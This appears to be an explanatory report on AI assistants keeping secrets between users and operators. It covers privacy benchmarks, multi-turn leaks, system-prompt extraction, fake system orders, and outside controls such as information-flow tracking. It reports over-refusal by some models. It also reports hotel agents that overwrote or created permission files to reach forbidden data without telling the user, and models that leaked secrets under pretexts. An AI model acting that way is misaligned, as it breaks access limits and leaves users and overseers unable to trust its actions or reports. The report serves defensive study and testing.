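A model that refuses everybody scores 100 for privacy and 0 for utility, and one that answers everybody scores the reverse. The table shows eight of the 26 models.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
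| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87.4 | 54.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave a secret to someone who wasn't allowed to have it, but it also withheld secrets from about four in ten people who were, which is called over-refusal. In the example of the engineer and the HR director, it would often refuse both, even though the director was on the list.

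A model doesn't always have to give up utility to gain privacy, though comparing only GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Sonnet 4.5 might suggest that it does. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, beat 18 of the other 25 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on both utility and privacy. GPT-5 Nano did badly on both, so its many refusals did little to protect privacy.

GLM-5.3's score corresponds to about 19 out of 1,000 unauthorized users gaining access, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company might accept that difference for meeting notes but not for passwords.

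### Leaks after several refusals

Most models became less reliable as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so the share of unauthorized users who succeeded rose from about one in 300 to one in 11. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by round five. The steepest decline usually came in the first six rounds. A single-question test would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

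In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorized user's request for access to a vault. After the user invented a pretext, it applied the rule only to the vault itself, revealing a valuable session ID stored inside while still stating that direct access was prohibited.

The average score also doesn't show how many scenarios contained a leak. In a closer analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of 77.8 but leaked to at least one unauthorized user in 36.3 percent of the scenarios. The score is an average over all unauthorized users, but a leak to any one of them is enough to expose the secret.

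Scores differed little between the four kinds of request and much more between models, so false claims of permission were not the main problem. In a different part of the benchmark, where models had to decide whose instructions took priority, job titles had some influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the person with the highest stated authority had the most junior job title. The other three models in that comparison followed the stated authority regardless of title.

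### The effect of other people in the conversation

Yang and colleagues repeated the access-control test with only one person, either an attacker or an authorized user, talking to the model. They kept the scenario, the attack and the number of rounds the same.

| Model | Privacy, several people | Privacy, one person | Utility, several people | Utility, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
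| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

GPT-5.2 got a perfect privacy score in group conversations, but it leaked information in 32 percent of conversations when alone with an attacker. When alone with authorized users, it gave them what they asked for 99.5 percent of the time. The content can't explain why it refused them in the group, because it gave them the same content in private. It seems to have become more likely to refuse everyone once some of the people present were making improper requests.

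In Muses-Bench, three of the four models protected secrets better in a group, whereas in the MuPPET experiment on personal notes, six of seven did worse. The extra people in MuPPET were all readers to keep secrets from, but in Muses-Bench they included authorized users. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of authorized users helps the model follow the policy. A company can't infer from either test alone how its assistant will behave in a different kind of group.

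### Simulated users and a single role

These conversations were synthetic. Three human judges rated each of 30 access-control scenarios and found them fairly plausible, averaging 4.06 out of 5. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user, the privacy scores of the three models they retested did not clearly change. But both simulators are language models following a script, and a determined employee might try approaches that neither would produce.

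Muses-Bench also had to put all the speakers into the single user role of today's chat formats. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking the speakers' names in the text, including XML tags, but these made little difference. A model trained with a separate, authenticated role for each person might do better, but this test can't measure how much better.

Yang and colleagues tested a partial substitute, a prompt that listed everyone's authenticated identity, role and authority and set out a procedure for resolving conflicts. They tested it only where users gave conflicting instructions, not for access control. The share of requirements that the models met rose from 60.2 to 67.5 percent for Qwen3 30B and fell from 73.7 to 68.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Giving a model a clearer policy therefore doesn't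 reliably improve its compliance.

### A language model as the permission filter

A company can use a separate step to check whether a user may ask a question and see the answer, rather than relying on the model that answers. *ARBITER* uses a language model for both checks. Its prompts describe the user's role in ordinary language, so an administrator can change a role without relabeling documents or training a new classifier.

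The accuracy of 85 percent comes from 389 questions about spells in the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may use only certain spells. ARBITER should have blocked 261 of them, so a filter that blocked everything would have been right 67 percent of the time. Judging by the reported precision and recall, ARBITER let through roughly 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones.

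An ordinary filter that matched the user's role to labels on the documents was 91 percent accurate and let through only about five forbidden questions. This comparison probably understates the filter's advantage over ARBITER, because the filter's leaks occurred when the answering model already knew the game's published rules and could describe a spell without the document. A model that had never been trained on A's bid couldn't reveal the $41.7 million figure without the document.

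The researchers tested only small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, that a company can run on its own machines. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes. ARBITER could be a useful extra check on questions that document labels don't cover, but these results give no reason to replace the labels with it.

### What an operator hides from users

Companies that build applications on another company's model, called operators, also have secrets to keep from their users. An operator controls its application through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. If company A runs an assistant that negotiates with suppliers, the system prompt might include the highest price A will pay for steel.

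According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*, AI companies had typically guarded their system prompts closely, because someone who can read the instructions may find a way around them. Anthropic instead published the prompts for its Claude app and now includes them in its public documentation. Publishing prompts works when they contain instructions about tone or features, which do little harm if users read them, but not when they contain confidential information such as a steel price.

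Muses-Bench also gives some idea of how well models keep such secrets, since the protected resource was in the model's instructions and the attackers were users. There is also evidence from ChatGPT. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a known extraction technique to obtain OpenAI's hidden template for memories, so that CIMemories could present facts in the same format.

Removing the instructions from the prompt may not hide them either. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and the model had evidently learned enough of it to reproduce it. Anthropic published the full text in January 2026.

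These cases show that extraction is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. Even a single leak of a secret like the price of steel can do lasting harm, because the supplier can use the figure in every later negotiation and pass it on to others.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

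This order helps protect an operator's secrets, because a supplier who tells A's assistant to ignore its instructions and reveal the top price is a user trying to overrule a developer. But it doesn't by itself settle a conflict between the engineer and the HR director, who are both users. Their company would have to give the model a rule about who may see what, as Yang and colleagues did.

Other parts of the Spec are relevant to cases without such a rule. OpenAI wants models to follow relevant social and professional norms and to consider the people their actions affect, which is close to what contextual integrity requires. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Models should also be truthful about what they know, so a model that keeps a secret should decline to share it rather than give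 a false answer.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI committed to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, it also promised to be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behavior. That second promise doesn't cover other companies' applications, so it wouldn't oblige A to publish its system prompt.

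*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If so, the examples may not help much with confidentiality, where models' mistakes mostly involve details within a subject they're right to discuss.

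OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Anthropic makes a similar admission in the constitution it publishes for its general-access Claude models, which it describes as a statement of its intentions. It promises to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from those intentions, for example in the reports it issues with new models.

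## The case for enforcing confidentiality outside the model

A company that can't rely on a model's judgment can keep secrets out of the model's reach instead. Bhatt and colleagues argue that only deterministic access control, which applies the same rule with the same result every time, can reliably prevent leaks between users. With the implicit steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Anything in a model's context or weights can influence its output.
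2. A model's refusal to reveal a secret is reliable only to some probability.
3. An attacker can try again, and nobody can recall a secret once it is out.
4. Controls outside the model can exclude data with certainty.
5. Confidentiality between principals should therefore rest on those controls.

### Influence and refusal

The first premise holds because a model computes the probability of every token from its weights and the whole context. Much of a long context may have no effect on a particular answer, but software can't easily tell which parts affected it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats everything a model writes as if it depended on everything it read. The paper also mentions a less cautious method, which looks for the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone.

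The second premise allows for models that refuse very reliably. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for hotel managers. The user was entitled to data on three hotels but was working on only one, and the researchers counted a leak whenever the assistant obtained data on another. When the user gave a plausible business reason for comparing hotels, Claude Opus 5 leaked in all 18 trials. It leaked in none of 18 when it had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. Three versions of GPT-5.6 leaked in none of 15 trials without the instruction and none of 15 with it.

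A plain instruction can evidently work well, but the 33 trials that included the instruction are statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10 percent. More trials without a leak would lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

### A small chance repeated many times

The formula for facts that leak over many messages, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to an attacker who makes *n* attempts, provided that each has the same independent probability *p* of success. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A model with a leak chance of 0.01 percent would reduce this to about 10 percent, but over 10,000 attempts the chance would again be about 63 percent. Limiting the number of attempts helps against one persistent attacker but does less to prevent accidental leaks, because 1,000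 employees who each ask ten ordinary questions create 10,000 opportunities for a leak every day.

Real attempts to extract a secret are seldom independent. In one of Baig and colleagues' tests, the user's message contained a fake system order to retrieve another hotel's data. Without a protective instruction, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each obeyed in all 18 trials, while Claude obeyed in none of 13 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 15. With two small models included, the order worked in 37 of 66 trials, or 56 percent. If every attempt independently had that chance of working, at least one of three would succeed 91 percent of the time. But the outcome depended on the model, so a single attempt was enough against Gemini while all 13 failed against Claude.

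Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks defeated a combination of two trained defenses every time, and 12 other defenses with similar ease. If the attempts are in one conversation, the model may also become less careful as the conversation goes on.

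For these reasons, a benchmark score is not a suitable value for *p* in the formula. The privacy scores in Muses-Bench, for example, are averages over many users, and GPT-5.2's score changed greatly when it was alone with an attacker. The formula shows how a small risk accumulates, but it can't predict when a particular assistant will leak a secret.

The harm from a leak also depends on the secret. Company A can change a leaked password within minutes, but it can't change its harbour bid after the deadline or make the engineer forget a colleague's salary.

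### What an outside control guarantees

Baig and colleagues mainly proposed removing the choice of hotel from the assistant's tool. The server used the user's session to determine which hotel's data to return, so the assistant could not choose another. In 56 trials with the same plausible request, the tool never returned another hotel's data, although at least 24 of the agents tried to get it.

Twelve agents got the data another way. The test software kept the user's permissions in an ordinary file, and these agents could run commands on the same computer. Seven overwrote the file, five created a new one, and none told the user. The real hotel system keeps the permissions in a digitally signed token that an agent can't forge without the identity provider's private key. When the researchers altered a token to widen its permissions, the deployed server rejected it.

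Certainty therefore depends on conditions outside the rule. Baig and colleagues list four: all data must pass through the control, the recorded permissions must be correct, nobody may alter them during a session, and the software must never reuse one user's database connection for another user. They met the last condition by opening a new connection for every request. Opening each connection took about 638 milliseconds over their network, compared with about 30 for a typical query, so engineers will be tempted to reuse connections.

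Even separate copies of the model don't guarantee isolation. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each department its own copy and its own document store. The design withstood 92 percent of 55 attack tests. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and from logs the departments shared.

Software isolation also fails, as the objection says and the recorded incidents show, but it usually fails differently from a model. Suppose a filter has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that exposes A's memo to a certain search. Repeating that search 1,000 times leaves the risk at 1 percent, because the search exposes the memo either every time or never. A model that leaks 0.1 percent of the time is ten times safer on the first attempt, but over 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least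 one leak rises to about 63 percent.

Once engineers find a fault in a filter, they can usually fix it and add a test to make sure it doesn't return. When a model has been persuaded to reveal a secret, there is no single line of code to correct. The contrast isn't perfect, because attackers can look for other faults in the software, and some faults depend on timing, like the one behind the ChatGPT outage of 2023.

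### Wrong permissions, missing context and better models

If a document's access control list is wrong, a filter that follows the list will leak the document every time an unauthorized person searches for it. A model might catch the error, for example by recognizing a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff and declining to quote it. This is a good reason to use the model's judgment as a second layer, where a mistake leaves the company no worse off than with the filter alone.

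Fixed rules also can't distinguish appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting a person lift the restrictions on a piece of confidential data in advance, but decided against it because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation. In their system, the person approves each release instead, although the researchers acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

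The strongest objection may be that models are improving. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the fake order in every trial, and the newer GPT-5.6 models never did. The newer models also ignored instructions hidden in hotel records, so they resisted all 30 attacks in the version of the tool that would have let them leak. But 30 attacks are too few to rule out a leak rate of up to 11 percent. A provider can also replace a model without asking its customers, so a company would need to repeat the tests after every update.

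How much this objection matters depends on what users lose because of the external control. B loses nothing when A's documents are excluded from its searches, because it has no legitimate use for them. There is no reason to rely on the model to protect those documents, however good it is. Within A, strict rules can make the assistant much less useful, and a low leak rate may be acceptable for meeting notes but not for salaries.

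### An outside gate that filtered requests

Muses-Bench includes an experiment with a control outside the model, but it tested conflicting instructions rather than secrets. Yang and colleagues used 368 scenarios in which people gave an assistant incompatible orders. Before the model read anything, an "oracle gate" removed everyone except the people with the highest authority. It is called an oracle because the researchers told it who those people were, which a real system would have to find out.

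With the gate, GPT-4o mini carried out the right instructions in 64.8 percent of scenarios, up from 49.5 percent. Qwen3 30B fell from 60.3 to 55.2 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing lower-ranking people's requests can simplify the decision but also remove context the model needs.

The gate determined whose instructions counted, but it didn't ensure that the model carried them out correctly. GPT-4o mini still failed in more than a third of the scenarios. The experiment doesn't show how well a gate protects secrets, because the gate removed requests rather than confidential documents. But it is a reason to measure whether an assistant can still do its job after a filter removes part of its context.

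### Tracking information until it leaves

The all-participants rule keeps a document out of the context if any reader of the answer lacks access to it. Information-flow control lets the model use the document but restricts where the results can go. Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, does this in three steps.

First, the software labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. Suppose A's engineer asks for a summary of the quay wall estimate and a subcontractor's latest email. The engineer and the project manager may read the estimate. They and the subcontractor may read the email, but the software marks it as untrusted because an outsider wrote it.

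Next, the software passes the labels on to anything the model derives from the data. As with stored summaries, only people who may read every source may read the result. Here, those people are the engineer and the project manager. The summary is also untrusted because one of its sources is untrusted.

Finally, the software checks the labels before it carries out an action. It may send the summary only if

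recipients ⊆ readers(summary)

Under one policy, the project manager may receive the information but the subcontractor may not, however the model words it. A second policy guards against prompt injection by permitting actions with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

With labels alone, reading one untrusted email would block most later actions. FIDES and CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) avoid this by using the model in two separate roles. A planner decides what to do but sees only a placeholder for the email, such as "email 1". A quarantined model reads the email and summarizes it but can't use any tools. The planner can then send the summary without seeing the text, and the software checks the labels.

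According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out tasks such as "schedule a meeting if someone has asked for one." The FIDES planner can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction or a stolen secret. The planner can also read the full text, but the text's restrictions then apply to its later actions.

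### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with prompt injections. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded against it in a separate test.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
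| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack with every agent. They reduced task completion less with FIDES than with the other agents, but FIDES still completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84 percent for the ordinary agent without checks. Some failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy against untrusted text forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. With the more capable o1 model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o, so better models also make outside controls more practical.

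Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES, because companies usually require a person to approve each consequential action rather than let an unprotected agent act alone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of the tasks and FIDES 50.1 percent. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planner about the policies in advance, completed 59.1 percent.

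### Leaks that labels miss

FIDES controls the direct flow of data but doesn't achieve noninterference, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose A's assistant asks a supplier for a discount only if A's bid is above $41 million. The email may contain nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals something about the bid. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block nearly every outside action after the assistant had read a secret. Its guarantee also doesn't cover information leaked through response times.

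FIDES is designed for an assistant with one trusted user, so a shared assistant needs stricter settings. By default, FIDES doesn't check the assistant's reply to the user. In a group chat, the software would have to treat each reply as a message to everyone present. Kolluri and colleagues also allow the agent to send data to people who aren't on its list of readers, provided that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. They assume the user intended the disclosure, but a project manager who intends to send the pay list to the engineer still has no right to do so.

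### A mediator who must know both bids

Access rules are least helpful when a task requires one agent to see secrets that the parties must keep from each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested language models as mediators that proposed trades between two agents. The mediator did best when it knew exactly how much each side valued the goods, and its proposals then came close to the greatest possible total gain. A filter that hid one side's valuations would have made the proposals worse.

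Suppose the port authority uses an assistant to compare A's sealed bid of $41.7 million with B's bid of $43 million. The assistant must read both bids, so the all-participants rule would prevent it from comparing them if A and B are to see the answer. But the companies can agree in advance on what the assistant may release.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. The model must keep nothing afterwards, and the parties need a way to verify that the system follows the agreement. In the harbour case, the inputs would be two prices, and the only permitted outputs would be "A" and "B".

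This release can't satisfy ordinary noninterference, because the winner depends on the bids. The appropriate requirement is that B learns nothing beyond the winner. If *b* is B's bid, then for any two bids *x* and *x′* that A might have made with the same winner,

Pr[B observes o | A bids x, B bids b] = Pr[B observes o | A bids x′, B bids b]

B still learns something about A's bid. If that bid was equally likely to be any of 100 values from $40.0 million to $49.9 million, B learns by losing with $43 million that it was one of the 30 values below that. If B could run the comparison repeatedly with different bids, it could find A's exact bid in at most seven runs by halving the range each time. The system therefore has to restrict the output and accept only one bid from each company.

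If the model can give only two possible answers, even a prompt injection that took full control of it could leak no more than one bit through the answer, though it could still make the model name the wrong winner. The response time must also be the same whatever the bids are, or it could leak information that the output rule blocks.

An ordinary program could compare two numbers more cheaply and reliably than a language model. Shumailov and colleagues see more use for a model when the inputs are unstructured, such as long written proposals. The companies would then probably want reasons for the decision, and free text could reveal almost anything in a rival's proposal. As a compromise, the model could choose one of eight standard reasons, such as "higher price" or "later completion date". With two possible winners, that makes 16 possible outputs, which reveal at most four bits of information.

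Cryptography can remove the need for one mediator who sees everything. In a negotiation method from *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), each party splits its private preferences into shares and divides them between two separate servers. Neither server can read the preferences alone, but together they can calculate with them. The protection fails if the servers collude. Shumailov and colleagues consider cryptographic methods infeasible for large, unstructured tasks, where language models are most useful.

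Some negotiations can work without a mediator. In the trading experiment, agents that negotiated directly did better than a mediator when information was limited. In one set of markets, all four models achieved a larger total gain when negotiating directly with coarse information than with full information. If each side has its own agent, an access rule can keep one side's secrets out of the other agent's context.

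### What confidential computing protects

A mediator's host could still read the bids or secretly change the prompt. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The hardware can also provide attestation, cryptographic evidence of what software is running. A and B could use it to check that the authority installed the agreed model and output rule.

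This protects the companies from the machine's operator, but not from mistakes in the software they have agreed to run. If B searches a shared index inside the protected area and the permission check is missing, the software decrypts A's memo and gives it to B. Attestation doesn't catch the mistake, because it only confirms that the expected program is running. B could also still detect hits in a shared prompt cache, because they return faster and B can measure the delay from outside the protected area.

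The hardware has limits too. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that protected processing kept data in memory confidential on ordinary processors but not on Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processors, where it also couldn't guarantee that nothing remained between tasks. Operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. Full attestation also requires the provider to share its code and sometimes the model itself, which many companies won't do. Side channels such as timing remain a risk.

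### Testing isolation with planted markers

A company needs to check that these controls work before relying on them. The simplest method is to put a different random marker in each tenant's data and search for it from every other account. Arceo and Narsing used a similar design with three invented tenants, each with 100 documents. For each configuration, they sent 300 searches for another tenant's documents and 300 permitted ones. The permitted searches matter because a broken search that returns nothing would pass a test for leaks. They also ran the searches without the filter, which confirmed that their test could detect a leak.

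Testers who look for markers only in the final answers miss most leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) compared detection methods on 200 text segments that an expert had labeled, 100 of which were leaks. Exact pattern matching found only 8 percent of the leaks, with no false alarms. A language model judge found 93 percent but flagged 6 percent of the harmless segments. Testers should therefore look for markers in the context that the model received, where the text is still in its original form, as well as in memories, caches and logs.

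Testers can't rely on an agent's own account, since none of the hotel agents that changed their permissions admitted it. Baig and colleagues used server records instead, but their first detector found only five of the 12 cases because it looked for new permission files and missed the agents that had overwritten the old one. Some agents also borrowed the session file of a neighboring trial, so the log listed their actions under that trial. Testers need to record which permissions the system applied to each request and which agent made it.

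### Paired runs that differ only in the secret

Markers can't reveal a secret's influence on an answer that never mentions the secret. To detect that influence, testers can run the same task twice with different secrets and compare everything the other user observes. For example, they could set A's bid at $41.7 million in one run and $44.2 million in the other, and in each run use B's account to ask the assistant to review B's draft bid.

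*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains that a single run can't reveal a violation of noninterference. In a deterministic system, two runs that differ only in the secret reveal a violation if their results differ. But language models often give different answers to identical requests, so testers have to repeat both runs and compare how often each result occurs. Suppose the assistant recommends a lower price in 60 of 100 runs with one secret and 40 of 100 with the other. The difference of 0.20 is nearly three times its standard error of 0.07, so it's unlikely to be chance. With only ten runs for each secret, the same difference (six against four) could easily be chance.

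An assistant might also name the right secret by coincidence. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, controlled for this by comparing sessions in which the agent had read a secret with otherwise identical sessions in which it hadn't. The study also used every candidate value as the secret in turn, so an agent's preference for one answer wouldn't look like a leak. For the harbour bid, testers could measure how often the assistant suggests $41.7 million without access to A's memo.

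The order of the runs can also mislead testers. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), researchers compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret and in which the agents never disclosed it. They trained a simple program to distinguish the two runs in each pair using features such as which tools the agents used. At best, the program was right 56.6 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The difference was more than chance could explain, but the researchers didn't count it as a leak because they hadn't randomized the order in which they generated the runs. Something else could have changed between the two runs, so a tester should choose at random which secret goes first in each pair.
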